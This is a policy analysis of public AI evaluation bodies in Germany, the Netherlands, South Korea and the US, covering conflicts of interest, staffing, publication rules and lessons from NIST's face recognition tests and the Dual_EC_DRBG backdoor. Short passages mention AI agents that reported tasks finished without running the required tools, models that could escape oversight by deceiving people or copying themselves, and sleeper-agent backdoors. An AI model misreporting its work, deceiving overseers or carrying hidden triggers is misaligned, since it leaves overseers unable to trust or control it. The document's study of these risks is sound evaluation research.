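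Soofi S beat other fully open models, such as Olmo 3 32B and Apertus 70B, on tests of German, English and programming, according to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026). In July the consortium revised its technical report to document a contamination incident, which usually means that test questions got into the training data. The consortium deserves credit for disclosing this, and the incident illustrates why someone other than the builder should check a model's scores.

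### The conflict of interest

The case against letting builders act as independent evaluators runs as follows:

1. An institute that builds a model gains if people think well of it, through licence fees, further grants and reputation.
2. It also gains if rival models look worse, because buyers and ministries are choosing between them.
3. If it sells advice or research to companies that make or use AI, it gains by keeping their goodwill.
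4. These interests can sway the judgement calls in a test, and outsiders usually cannot repeat it to find out.
5. Outsiders therefore have good reason to discount the institute's findings about its own models, its rivals and its clients.

TNO has a stake in GPT-NL. TNO's *GPT-NL* page in the portfolio of its venture arm promotes the model as a "trustworthy, viable alternative" to those of big technology companies. The slides go further and state that GPT-NL meets every requirement of the EU AI Act, data protection law and copyright, a judgement one would normally want from someone else. They also guarantee users protection from "sleeper agents", harmful behaviours that stay hidden in a model until something triggers them. Running a model on one's own computers keeps data in-house, but it cannot guarantee that the model has no hidden behaviour. A careful evaluator would not make that promise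 about any model, and it is uncomfortable to see it from an institute that also advises on evaluation.

GPT-NL's builders have also chosen comparisons that suit them. In the slides, they say it summarises text better than OLMo2, an open research model, and in the progress report they say it does so better than GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Both claims may well be true, and the team had far less money than OpenAI, but a buyer in 2026 is unlikely to be considering GPT-3. TNO's own evaluation specialists warn that model producers pick their benchmarks and use the results as marketing.

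An institute's stake in its rivals' results is clearest in the interior ministry's pilots, where TNO is helping to compare its own model, GPT-NL, with a commercial competitor for a customer that may later choose between them. Nothing suggests that TNO has skewed the comparison, but somebody has to decide which questions to ask, how long to spend tuning each model, and whether a clumsy but correct answer counts as good. TNO's engineers know GPT-NL much better than the competitor, so they could easily get better results from it without meaning to.

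Fraunhofer illustrates the problem of client goodwill better than TNO does. On its *AI Assessment Catalog* page, Fraunhofer IAIS offers to help companies assess their AI and make it trustworthy. A presentation by Wrobel (2023), one of the catalogue's authors, lists independent testing, fixing the risks that testing finds, consulting, software and licensing. A company that pays IAIS to fix those risks will expect the next assessment to go well.

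GPT-NL's entire budget, which covers several years and three partners, equals less than 2 percent of TNO's turnover in 2025. TNO could easily survive the model's failure, but the people who have spent two years on it have much more at stake. The conflict of interest is therefore strongest inside particular teams, which makes it easier to manage than if the whole institute depended on one product. But ministers have presented these models as steps towards European independence in technology, and an institute that found its own national model unsafe would disappoint the government that funds it.

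### Does building a model make better evaluators?

Defenders of the arrangement reply that people learn to test models by making them. When the Dutch project began, TNO's *The Netherlands starts realisation GPT-NL, its own open AI-language model* (2023) listed stronger public expertise among the project's purposes. The argument has force, because reading about models is a poor substitute for working on them. Someone who has cleaned training data knows how test questions slip into it, and someone who has fine-tuned a model (trained it further for a particular task) knows how easily its behaviour changes.

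However, building GPT-NL gives TNO only some of the skills needed to evaluate frontier AI. The model can handle about 3,000 words at a time, whereas evaluators of AI agents must follow long sequences of actions. TNO's slides also divide the later training of a model into supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. According to the slides, the team concentrated on supervised fine-tuning in 2025 and expects to make a model safer during preference tuning. A team that has not yet done much preference tuning has limited experience of how safety training works or fails.

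The skill doesn't require a commercial stake either. An institute could train small models for research, or fine-tune open ones to see how their safeguards break, without offering any of them to customers. Its evaluators would learn much the same things. This is politically difficult because a ministry can more easily justify spending €13.5 million on a national language model than on a series of experiments that nobody will use.

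If the institutes keep both building and testing AI, they can limit the conflict of interest in three main ways. The first is to separate the departments, so that testers report to different managers and their budgets do not depend on the model's success. This suits Fraunhofer in principle, because its institutes are separate profit centres and most of them build no language models. But the assessment catalogue is based at IAIS, and Fraunhofer IIS's *Soofi announces model for industrial AI in Europe* identifies Soofi's technical project lead as an IAIS team leader. At TNO, the toolkit and GPT-NL both appear under the programme name "Responsible AI that works". Different people may do the building and the testing, but a credible separation would have to divide IAIS and that TNO programme internally.

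Recusal, where an institute declines work in which it has a stake, avoids the conflict of interest more cleanly. IAIS could refuse to assess Soofi S and still examine a hospital's imaging software. But a general-purpose model competes with almost every model that a government would want tested, so an institute that built one and recused itself from assessing its rivals would have no role in frontier evaluation.

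Outside review looks the most promising. The institute would set its test plan in advance, as LNE did for Median Technologies, and another body would approve the choice of tasks. The institute would save every answer, and the reviewers would regrade a sample without knowing which model had produced it. They could do this without access to the model, which matters when a developer has given access to only one evaluator. They would still miss weaknesses that the institute had not looked for hard enough, so a few reviewers should also run their own attacks if the developer allows it. This is easier for open models, but Fraunhofer IIS's *Soofi* page says the developers will accept feedback from the open-source community only after a testing phase with industry partners.

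### Pay rules in Germany and the Netherlands

Both institutes must also compete with AI companies for evaluators. Germany's annual federal budget law allows institutional grants only on condition that recipients give their staff no better terms than comparable federal employees receive. The condition also applies to project grants if public grants cover most of the recipient's total spending. A collective agreement can provide otherwise, and the finance ministry can allow exceptions for compelling reasons.

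A further exception, under the Academic Freedom Act of 2012 (*Wissenschaftsfreiheitsgesetz*), lets Fraunhofer pay scientific staff more if the extra money does not come, directly or indirectly, from German public funds. In practice, this mostly means income from companies. To match a developer's offer to a good red-teamer, a Fraunhofer institute would therefore need industrial clients to fund the extra pay, so gaining competence this way would also make it more dependent on industry.

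The Dutch *Wet normering topinkomens* limits the total pay of senior executives in the public and semi-public sector, including TNO's, to €246,000 in 2025, counting pension contributions. It does not cap the pay of researchers or engineers, including those who evaluate AI systems. TNO could legally pay an AI specialist more than its chief executive, although few employers would want to, and it would have to disclose any pay above the limit.

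Frank Brinkkemper, who manages research and development for GPT-NL, says the Netherlands has the people to build such a model, and his team of 25 is some evidence for that. But its members joined to create the first Dutch language model of its kind, and TNO may find it harder to attract them to a job testing other people's models.

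## South Korea's AI Safety Institute inside the research institute ETRI

South Korea set up its AI Safety Institute inside one existing body, ETRI, while France assembled its own, INESIA, from four. The South Korean institute opened on 27 November 2024 in Pangyo, a technology district near Seoul, and represents the country in the international network that INESIA also belongs to. On the opening day, 24 organisations from industry, universities and research agreed to work with it, according to Asia Business Daily's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub*.

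The government probably chose ETRI, which already had researchers, because the institute could open there before it had a legal basis. Seoul had hosted an international AI summit in May 2024, and Britain, the United States and Japan already had similar institutes, but South Korea had no law under which to found one. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, the country's general law on AI, on 26 December 2024, and it took effect in January 2026, according to the OECD.

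Placing the institute inside ETRI made it dependent on ETRI. Lee Jeong-heon, a member of parliament, argues that this arrangement makes it harder for the institute to hire specialists and evaluate independently. Kim Dong-won (2026) reported in *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐* that Lee wants to amend the Act to give the institute its own budget and control over its staff.

### Tasks and legal powers

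Article 12 of the Act allows the science minister to run the institute but does not require it. The institute's founding director, Kim Myung-joo, reproduced the article in a set of slides, *보다 안전한 AI 생태계와 디지털 시민의식* (2025). It lists six tasks:

1. defining and analysing AI risks
2. studying safety policy
3. researching criteria and methods for evaluation
4. researching safety technology and standards
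5. cooperating with other countries
6. helping to make AI systems safe under Article 32 of the Act

The third task is research on how to evaluate. None of the listed tasks entitles the institute to demand a model, a document or an interview, and it cannot stop a release. The director told Kim Dong-won (2026), in *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*, that the institute supplies evidence, and that companies and the government decide whether to release a model or restrict a dangerous function.

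The institute aims to go well beyond what TNO's toolkit or Fraunhofer's catalogue covers. The examples of risk in Korea AISI's *AI Safety Assessment* include models that could help someone obtain chemical or biological weapons, and models that could escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves.

### Staff, money and computers

In September 2026 the institute's evaluation office had only seven staff, six who tested models and one who dealt with law and norms. Kim Dong-won compared South Korea with three other countries, mostly using figures from Lee's office.

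| | Staff | Planned staff | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 6 technical evaluators | – | 8.9bn won |
| United States | 34 | 80 | about 23bn won |
| Japan | 31 | 60 in 2026, later 200 | over 80bn won |
| Britain | about 200, over 100 of them technical | – | about 122bn won |

The staff figures exaggerate the gap somewhat, because the South Korean figure leaves out the institute's policy and research offices. The budget gap is harder to dismiss because Britain spends almost 14 times as much, even though South Korea's institute had expected "sharply increased funding" for 2026 (Yoo, 2025, *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks*).

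The institute evaluated 42 models in the 16 months from January 2025 to April 2026. If six people had worked on nothing else, each model would have received about ten weeks of one person's time. That is enough to run benchmarks and study the answers, but very little for a serious attempt to break a frontier model's safeguards in chemistry, biology and hacking.

The institute also has only five GPU servers, two of them rented. Lee's office considers these too few for models with trillions of parameters. The shortage matters most for open models, which the institute could otherwise study in most depth, because closed models run on their developers' computers.

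### ETRI's standard for testing AI

ETRI has its own testing expertise. ETRI researcher Jeon Jong-hong proposed ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, a technical specification for testing AI systems, and edited it with Stuart Reid, a software-testing specialist, over about five years. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC adopted it in November 2025.

The specification adapts existing software-testing standards to AI. Testers first identify what could go wrong and concentrate on the greatest risks. They check the training data for problems such as under-represented groups of people, then test the trained model. The specification also covers tests for bias, for vulnerability to inputs designed to fool the model, and for drift, a loss of accuracy as conditions change after the system enters use.

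A common procedure helps laboratories check each other's work. But the specification grew out of projects on medical devices, where the maker can usually state the task, the patients and the acceptable error. Evaluators of frontier models need more help with red teaming, and Jeon's companion standard on red teaming is not due until December 2027. ETRI's standards researchers also work in a different unit from the AI Safety Institute, so their success is weak evidence of the institute's skill. ETRI also builds models, so it has the same conflict of interest as Fraunhofer and TNO. For example, it compared its Safe LLaVA model with rivals on a benchmark that ETRI itself created.

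### The Kanana evaluation

The institute's best-known result concerns Kanana Essence 1.5, a model from Kakao, which runs South Korea's dominant messaging app. The science ministry published the result on 29 December 2025 as the country's first AI safety evaluation. The institute and the Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA), a South Korean standards and testing body, tested Kanana on several safety benchmarks and compared it with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral AI's Mistral 0.3. Kanana scored higher than both, according to MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025).

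This is a modest finding. Kanana beat models that Meta and Mistral AI had released in mid-2024, well over a year earlier. Edaily describes the three models as similar in scale, which makes the comparison fairer but also means that none was a frontier model. A higher score than Llama 3.1 also does not establish that Kanana is safe enough for any particular use. The ministry said it wanted to build South Korea's ability to test advanced models with its own tools, and the evaluation makes more sense as practice for that than as a judgment of Kakao's safeguards.

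Kakao later ran a similar test itself. In August 2026 it reported that its two small Kanana-2 models had each scored 0.70 for safety, against 0.68 and 0.66 for comparable Google models, according to Open Source For You's *Kanana-2 Outscores Gemma And Qwen On AI Safety*. TTA, the university KAIST and Kakao had developed the benchmark, AssurAI, by November 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *Kakao's Lightweight AI Model 'Kanana-2' Outperforms Google and Alibaba in Safety Evaluation*. That was a month before the official evaluation, so TTA was helping to evaluate a company with which it had just built a safety benchmark. There is no sign that anyone favoured Kanana, but it would help to know who wrote the official questions.

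### What the public can see of the other evaluations

The public knows much less about the other models. In May 2026 the institute published the names of the 42 models and the kinds of test used, but not the results (Lee Na-yeon, 2026, *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로*).

A month later the institute and its counterpart in Singapore published a fuller report on whether AI agents leak data during ordinary office tasks. Some agents did their tasks well but handled sensitive information badly. Others had not run the tools a job required but still reported it as finished, much like the models in France's cybersecurity tests. The report included detailed figures but replaced the models' names with letters, so a company choosing an agent could not tell which products had these problems.

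In June the director promised to publish nearly everything from future evaluations unless the company refused, and said some models might stay anonymous. This is an improvement on a bare list, but developers can still veto publication. If the institute tested ten models, four did badly, and the developers of those four refused publication, the public would see six good reports and might conclude that models are generally safe. The institute could correct much of this bias by naming the companies that refuse, without revealing any results.

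Lee Na-yeon also reports that some in the industry suspect the institute held back results partly because they would expose a gap between foreign and South Korean models, including those in the science ministry's own national foundation model programme. The suspicion is hard to test from outside, but a South Korean company won the only evaluation with a named model and a published result.

In Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?*, the ministry argues in its defence that public evaluations of commercial models are "very few and exceptional" anywhere. By its count in August 2026, Britain had taken part in only two, both with the United States, while Japan, Singapore, the EU, Canada, France and Australia had published none. The comparison with France is fair, since INESIA had published no evaluation of a frontier model by then. But the same article describes a British report on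 how an OpenAI model attacked a simulated company network, and the US government had evaluated GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, in July. South Korea was ahead of many governments, but not of Britain or the United States, which had the most experience.

### Testing after release

The ministry's reply also did not address a second problem, which was that none of the 42 evaluations took place before the model's release. The director has since mentioned helping with advance checks for Kakao and the National Assembly, but these appear to have concerned AI that an organisation was about to use, which may already have been on the market.

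Later testing can still be valuable because the institute can find out how a model behaves in Korean and compare a developer's claims with what customers get. If the model is open, the institute can also remove the safeguards and measure what the model can do without them.

With a closed model, the institute can examine only the version the developer sells, in which a filter may hide a dangerous ability. It also cannot tell what the developer changed shortly before release, or how a more capable unreleased model behaves. Evaluators can examine open models more thoroughly, but late testing is more harmful with them because the developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded, whereas it can repair a fault in a closed model for everyone.

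Money Today found no legal or institutional channel through which South Korea could receive a model before release. This is partly because Article 12 gives the institute research tasks but no power to obtain anything. Foreign developers also have little reason to volunteer their models. The director told Kim Dong-won that companies do not invite an evaluator in just because it wants to come, and that the institute would need diplomacy and new rules as well as better skills.

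Testing before release can happen without a legal power, since five developers already take part in such testing in America. An easier option for the South Korean ministry would be to make it a condition of support under its programme for national foundation models, which the institute already evaluates. The ministry did not tell Money Today whether it would introduce testing before release for any developer.

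### The memorandum with OpenAI

The institute signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI on 17 June 2026. It was OpenAI's fourth with a national AI safety institute, after those with the United States, Britain and Japan. Digital Today reports that the two will share methods, benchmarks and good practice for testing high-risk uses, as well as technical information for an evaluation suited to the Korean language and Korean society. They left the specific projects and timetable to later talks.

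None of this requires OpenAI to hand over an unreleased model. The ministry made its own agreements with Google DeepMind in April and Anthropic in June. Only the Anthropic agreement goes somewhat further on paper, because it provides for red teaming of AI agents, but red teaming can be done on a model that any customer can buy.

The list of 42 models ends in April, too early to show any effect of the memorandum. In August, though, the ministry still knew of no evaluation before release, and in November, five months after the signing, the director described access to unreleased models as a future task. The memorandum may have improved the institute's methods, but there is no evidence that it has led to early access.

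### Assessing risk and helping companies compete

At the opening in 2024, the director said the institute would develop ways to "assess and prevent or minimize various risks" from AI and would be a body that "supports domestic AI companies in minimizing risk factors that hinder their global competitiveness". Korea AISI also promises on its website to help South Korean companies enter the global market, and its *AI Safety Policy* lists a safety consulting service. In the 2025 slides, the director also called the institute the "AI Sherpa Institute", after the guides who help climbers up mountains.

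The aims of making AI safer and helping companies sell it abroad are often compatible. A company that learns privately of a fault and repairs it has a safer product and a better chance of selling it abroad. The director wants other countries to accept South Korean test results so that companies don't have to repeat similar tests in each market, which would save money without lowering any standard.

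Publishing a bad result could help the public but hurt a South Korean company. If the institute found that a national foundation model gave dangerous help with a pathogen and its foreign rivals did not, prompt publication would serve users, while silence would protect the company and spare the ministry embarrassment. The ministry oversees the institute and sponsors the model programme, so this conflict of interest would remain even if the institute left ETRI. Lee's proposal for a separate budget and staff would help more if it also let the institute publish without the consent of the ministry or the developer.

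In an interview with Kim Dong-won (2026), *AI 위험 검증하는 나라로…韓, '제3자 평가국' 노린다*, the director said that South Korea would be willing to evaluate AI for the United States and China if neither would let the other inspect its systems. The director called this a hope, and said that South Korea would first need frontier technology and stronger evaluation skills. This role would make impartiality even more important, because both governments would have to believe that an institute set up partly to help South Korean companies would fairly judge the models of their American and Chinese competitors.

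## NIST's record in face recognition testing and cryptographic standards

NIST, the US measurement institute, already has some of the international trust that South Korea's AI Safety Institute hopes to earn. Companies from China, India, Vietnam and many other countries have sent it their face recognition software, knowing it would publish the results under their names. But in 2006 NIST issued a cryptographic standard that included a random-number generator from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service. The NSA could probably predict the generator's output.

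### How the face recognition tests work

Face recognition software turns a photograph of a face into a list of numbers and compares that list with one from another photograph to produce a similarity score. In one-to-one verification, a phone or a passport gate checks whether two photographs show the same person. In one-to-many identification, the software searches a database, for example to catch someone applying for a visa under a second name.

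The current one-to-one programme began in February 2017 and has run almost continuously since. NIST called it the Face Recognition Vendor Test until 2023 and now calls it the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation. A test has four steps:

1. A developer sends NIST working software and gives permission to publish the results. According to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016), a page last updated in 2025, a developer may submit a new version every four months.
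2. NIST runs the software, exactly as submitted, on photographs that the developer has never seen.
3. NIST counts the errors.
4. NIST publishes the results for each named algorithm, good or bad.

NIST's main safeguard is to keep the test photographs "sequestered" (*Face Recognition Vendor Test*, 2020), which stops developers from training their software on them. Most of the photographs come from government work, such as visa applications and police mugshots. The contents list of NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2017) also includes child exploitation images, which NIST could not reasonably have released for others to check.

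Published scores can still slowly leak information about NIST's hidden test images. A developer that could submit every day might use the scores to see which changes helped, and gradually fit its software to those images. The four-month interval between submissions makes this much harder.

### Two kinds of error

Patrick Grother, the NIST scientist who runs the tests, explained in Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018) that no single percentage can express a system's accuracy. The operator chooses a threshold, and the software declares a match if the similarity score reaches it. This can go wrong in two ways:

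- The **false match rate** is the share of comparisons between *different* people that score at or above the threshold.
- The **false non-match rate** is the share of comparisons between photographs of the *same* person that score below it.

Suppose an airport tests a passport gate on 100,000 pairs of photographs that show different people and 1,000 pairs that show the same person. The numbers are invented.

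| Threshold | False matches | False match rate | False non-matches | False non-match rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 200 | 0.2% | 5 | 0.5% |
| 60 | 10 | 0.01% | 20 | 2% |
| 70 | 1 | 0.001% | 80 | 8% |

Raising the threshold from 60 to 70 would stop nine out of ten of the remaining impostors but turn away four times as many genuine travellers. The software is the same in every row, so a vendor could make it look excellent or terrible by quoting only one of the two rates. To compare products fairly, NIST sets each one's threshold to give the same false match rate and then compares their false non-match rates.

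### The 2019 study of demographic differences

The programme's best-known study, *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), tested whether these errors are equally common across demographic groups. It ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images were US mugshots, photographs from visa and immigration benefit applications, and border crossing photographs. Only the mugshots had race recorded, so for the other images the researchers used country of birth instead and limited the analysis to 24 countries with little long-distance immigration.

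False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100. In the good-quality application photographs, they were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. They were two to five times higher for women than for men, and also higher for children and the elderly. Several algorithms from China did well on East Asian faces, which suggests that training data matter, though the researchers did not investigate causes. False non-match rates varied much less, usually by less than a factor of three.

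Many academic studies had missed part of the differences between groups because they adjusted the threshold for each group to equalize false match rates. Grother and colleagues used one threshold for everybody, as real systems normally do, so their results showed the differences as they would appear at a border.

The consequences can be large when police or officials search a database. If the software compares a new face with *N* others, and each comparison independently has a false match rate of *f*, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*N*</sup>. At a rate of 0.001 percent, a search of 10,000 people has about a 10 percent chance of producing a false match. For a group with ten times that rate, the chance is about 63 percent if the people in the database are from the same group. Some search algorithms work differently, and for a few of them, including one from the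 French company Idemia, the study found no detectable difference in false matches between groups.

### Results in 2026

NIST's one-to-one table listed 451 developers in October 2026. The figures below are false non-match rates, so lower is better. They come from *FRTE 1:1 Verification*, a summary of NIST's results by Neurotechnology, a company that participated in the testing.

| Photographs compared | False match rate | Best developer | Median developer |
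|---|---|---|---|
| Two mugshots | 0.001% | 0.20% | 0.44% |
| Two mugshots at least 12 years apart | 0.001% | 0.19% | 0.61% |
| Visa and border | 0.0001% | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| Visa and border, head angles at least 45° apart | 0.0001% | 0.24% | 3.85% |
| Two border photographs | 0.0001% | 0.28% | 4.70% |
| Border and unattended kiosk | 0.001% | 3.34% | 13.17% |

With good mugshots, the leading product fails to recognise about one person in 500, and even the median product does well. At a kiosk with no operator, where people look down or stand partly out of the frame, the best product fails about one time in 30 and the median product about one time in eight. Mugshot results alone would therefore give a buyer far too favourable a view of how well these products work at a kiosk.

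NIST also publishes demographic results for each algorithm by name. The table in *FRTE Demographics* gives each algorithm's best and worst false match rates across groups defined by region of birth, age and sex, and the ratio between the two. This is more useful to a buyer than an industry average, because most systems use only one algorithm. NIST last updated the table in March 2025.

### Why people trust the results, and what they leave out

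Developers give NIST permission to publish before they know their scores, so the published results include unflattering ones. Developers tested by South Korea's AI Safety Institute, by contrast, can refuse publication afterwards. In January 2026, for example, an Entrust algorithm tested by NIST ranked 178th at matching visa and border photographs, which was still more than 100 places better than its predecessor, according to Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE*.

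A high rank is valuable in marketing. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that its latest results in the one-to-many test reaffirmed its "leadership in trusted biometrics". NIST measures error rates, which are only part of what makes a system trustworthy, and it states in its reports that naming a product does not imply endorsement. But the publicity helps explain why hundreds of companies volunteer for a test they might do badly in.

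The programme appears to run on public money. NIST is part of the Commerce Department and relies on annual appropriations from Congress. In a report on face recognition for travellers, NIST thanks US Customs and Border Protection for its support and other homeland security offices for image data. These agencies use face recognition, so they have a stake in NIST's findings. But a border agency that wants to buy good software gains little from a flattering report on bad software, so its interest in accuracy mostly matches NIST's. NIST also published the 2019 findings, which reflected badly on a technology these agencies rely on.

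Grother and colleagues quote critics' complaint that tests on standard portraits "don't translate to everyday scenarios". They reply that the large differences in false matches appeared even in high-quality photographs, and that the border pictures were of lower quality. This is a good answer to the claim that poor photography explains the differences. But the study did not use surveillance video, so police cannot use it to estimate how often the software would fail on such footage. NIST's 2023 results included press-style photographs of people who were not posing, but none of the six kinds of comparison in the current table includes such photographs.

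The tests also don't cover the stage at which some of the worst mistakes happen. Police often set the threshold to zero and ask for, say, the 50 most similar faces, from which an officer picks a suspect. The outcome then depends on the officer, whom NIST does not test. The tested algorithms may also differ from those on sale, because developers may submit prototypes. Grother and colleagues advise owners to test their own system on their own images, but few people who cite a NIST ranking have probably done so.

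A ranking also changes what companies work on. From 2017 NIST gave developers data on demographic differences in the hope of reducing them. Grother and colleagues concede that the tests still mainly rewarded participants for reducing false non-matches overall. They planned to change the reporting to encourage developers to equalise false match rates.

### A random-number generator from the NSA

Encryption software needs random numbers to make secret keys. A computer gathers a small amount of real randomness, such as tiny variations in timing, and uses an algorithm to stretch it into as many numbers as it needs. Anyone who can predict those numbers can work out the keys, however strong the rest of the encryption is.

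NIST writes cryptographic standards for US government systems that handle unclassified information, and companies around the world follow them. In June 2006 it published a standard with four algorithms for generating random bits. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA, although the standard listed only two NIST employees as authors.

The algorithm uses two public values, *P* and *Q*. Whoever chooses them can arrange to know a secret number that links the two. Someone with that number and a short stretch of the output can work out the generator's internal state and predict all later output. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) compares the secret number to a skeleton key that an honest designer would not have kept. Outsiders could not tell whether the NSA had kept the number.

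NIST had several warnings:

- In October 2004 John Kelsey of NIST asked Don Johnson, an industry cryptographer on the project, where *Q* came from. Johnson replied that the NSA had rejected a safer way of generating it and had not allowed him to discuss the idea publicly.
- In 2005 members of the industry committee drafting a parallel standard, NIST among them, learned that a back door was possible.
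- In March and May 2006 cryptographers in Norway and the Netherlands showed that the output was not properly random. NIST published the standard in June anyway.
- In August 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, described the possible back door at a public conference. NIST kept the algorithm, replying to a critic that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers.

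NIST had two simple fixes available. It could have chosen new values in public by a procedure anyone could check, or discarded more of each output, which would have removed the bias and made the back door impractical. Instead it added an optional method for generating other values, but still recommended the NSA's values and required any product seeking NIST certification to include them.

On 5 September 2013 the *New York Times*, *ProPublica* and the *Guardian* reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. According to the *Times*, classified memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered a weakness in Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that NIST had standardized. Days later NIST advised people to stop using the algorithm. In December Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make it the default in a widely used software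 library. More than 50 certified products or components included the algorithm.

### The 2014 review and the reforms

NIST's director asked the institute's outside advisory board, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, to investigate. The board recruited seven experts, including Ron Rivest, a co-inventor of RSA encryption, and Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton. *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014) contains their separate assessments. NIST had chosen who would oversee its own review, but the experts were still tough on the institute. The NSA sent nobody to their main meeting, and the experts could not see its correspondence with NIST until the NSA had cleared it.

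Felten thought it "highly likely" that the NSA had built in a back door, but accepted that NIST had believed otherwise in good faith. Steven Lipner of Microsoft, another of the experts, noted that nobody had confirmed the allegations. NIST's decision to standardise the algorithm was wrong in either case. NIST staff admitted to the experts that they had asked whether there was a back door, when they should have asked whether to standardise an algorithm that could have one.

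Part of the problem was that nobody at NIST, according to Felten, was then an expert in elliptic curves, the mathematics behind the algorithm. In an internal draft on the algorithm's security, Kelsey wrote "here's the limit of my competence" and asked for help from outsiders, including "one of the NSA guys". NIST staff were also short of time, and the Defense Department was already using the algorithm. A 2002 federal law required NIST to consult the NSA but did not require it to follow the agency's advice.

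NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology concluded that NIST could keep seeking the NSA's advice but had to be able to assess and reject it. By then NIST had removed the algorithm from a revised draft of the standard. NIST (2015) reported that it had put an extra $6 million into cryptography and related work, planned to hire more specialists, and was renegotiating its agreement with the NSA. It also promised to hold open competitions for new standards where experts had not yet agreed on an approach, and to publish all comments on its drafts, including the NSA's, unless the law prevented it.

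That exception could matter a lot, since much of what the NSA knows is classified. The new specialists were probably the most useful reform, because NIST's right to reject advice does little good if its staff cannot tell when the advice is bad.

### Independence from the rest of the state

NIST had no commercial reason to favour Dual_EC_DRBG, since its income did not depend on RSA or any other seller of encryption. A check for industry funding would therefore have found nothing wrong. The pressure came from another government agency, which had greater expertise and an interest in reading other people's messages.

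Public funding therefore does not determine which other agencies an evaluator must consult or what they would gain from a wrong result. A border agency wants face recognition to work, whereas an intelligence agency can benefit from a hidden weakness. The intelligence agency might likewise prefer that an AI evaluator not disclose a flaw in a widely used model, so that the agency could exploit it.

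The Dual_EC_DRBG specification was public, and outsiders found its flaw, but they had no way to make NIST act. Outsiders cannot see the images in NIST's face recognition tests, so they have to trust the results it reports. An AI evaluator with hidden test questions would need similar trust. Outside review, which would also help Fraunhofer and TNO, could earn it some of that trust, especially if the reviewers came from several countries.

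### What evaluators of general-purpose AI could copy

The easiest feature of NIST's face recognition testing to copy is that developers agree, before testing starts, to have their results published. An evaluator, including the part of NIST that now tests frontier models, could refuse to begin until the developer had agreed to publication under its own name, after a short delay for repairs. Developers would be hard to persuade. Face recognition companies want the publicity and compete for government customers, while the leading AI companies are already famous. Governments could make participation a condition of buying a model.

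Evaluators could also report two error rates for a model's safeguards, the share of dangerous requests they let through and the share of harmless requests they block. Making a filter stricter lowers the first and raises the second, as with the passport gate. Suppose an evaluator adjusts two filters so that each refuses 1 percent of ordinary chemistry questions, then finds that one lets through 2 percent of dangerous requests and the other 15 percent. This comparison is much fairer than a single safety score, which a developer could raise by making the model refuse almost everything. But evaluators have to use judgement to decide which requests are dangerous, while whether two photographs show the same person is a matter of fact.

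Hidden test data are the hardest feature of NIST's face recognition testing to copy. Developers give NIST their software, so the test images never leave NIST. But the developer of a closed model usually keeps it on its own computers, so the evaluator has to send the questions there. After a single use, the questions are no longer reliably secret, because the developer could record them and train its next model on them, perhaps without anyone intending to cheat.

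The problem largely disappears for open models, because the evaluator can download the model and run it in its own laboratory. The developer of a closed model could install a copy on computers the evaluator controls, but would worry about the model being stolen. A contract could forbid the developer from keeping the questions, but the evaluator would have trouble detecting a breach.

Evaluators can partly check for leaked questions by mixing old questions with new ones of similar difficulty. If last year's model answered 60 percent of both sets correctly and this year's model answers 90 percent of the old set but only 65 percent of the new, the old questions have probably leaked. The evaluator then has to discard them and write more, which is expensive. NIST gets millions of photographs as a by-product of police and border work, but a hard question about biology or computer security may take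 an expert hours to write. Even a large supply of secret questions would not replace red teaming, in which the attacker reads each answer before deciding what to try next.

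## The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST

The part of NIST that tests frontier models opened under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 it had become CAISSI. The last two letters stand for "super intelligence", the term the federal government now uses for AI. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts call the term more aspirational than accurate. The centre's best-known evaluations still carry the name CAISI.

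Its purpose has changed too. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre is industry's main point of contact in government for testing AI. It leads unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. It also examines the systems of "adversary" countries, tracks international competition, opposes "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad, and works for US "dominance" of international standards. A measurement institute would normally want the best standard to win, whichever country proposed it. Of the five focus areas NIST listed for the centre in a March 2026 presentation, three concerned the adoption of American AI or competition with China, and two concerned security.

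Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* cites two sources familiar with the centre who say it still tests frontier models under its new mission, as it did under Biden. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed the 2025 change because the centre would still evaluate domestic and foreign models, but said the centre needed enough resources and authority.

### Money, staff and leadership

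The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Transformer puts its 2026 funding at about $15 million, which includes a year's share of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. Relying on a loan for a third of its money makes it hard for the centre to promise staff long careers. In September it had 34 staff, fewer than half the number it plans to have.

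Some of the center's staff are very good. Paul Christiano, who once led model alignment work at OpenAI, heads the center's AI safety work. But most federal salaries are capped at a little under $200,000 a year, far less than a frontier developer can pay an experienced researcher, and ABC News reports that the center has lost staff.

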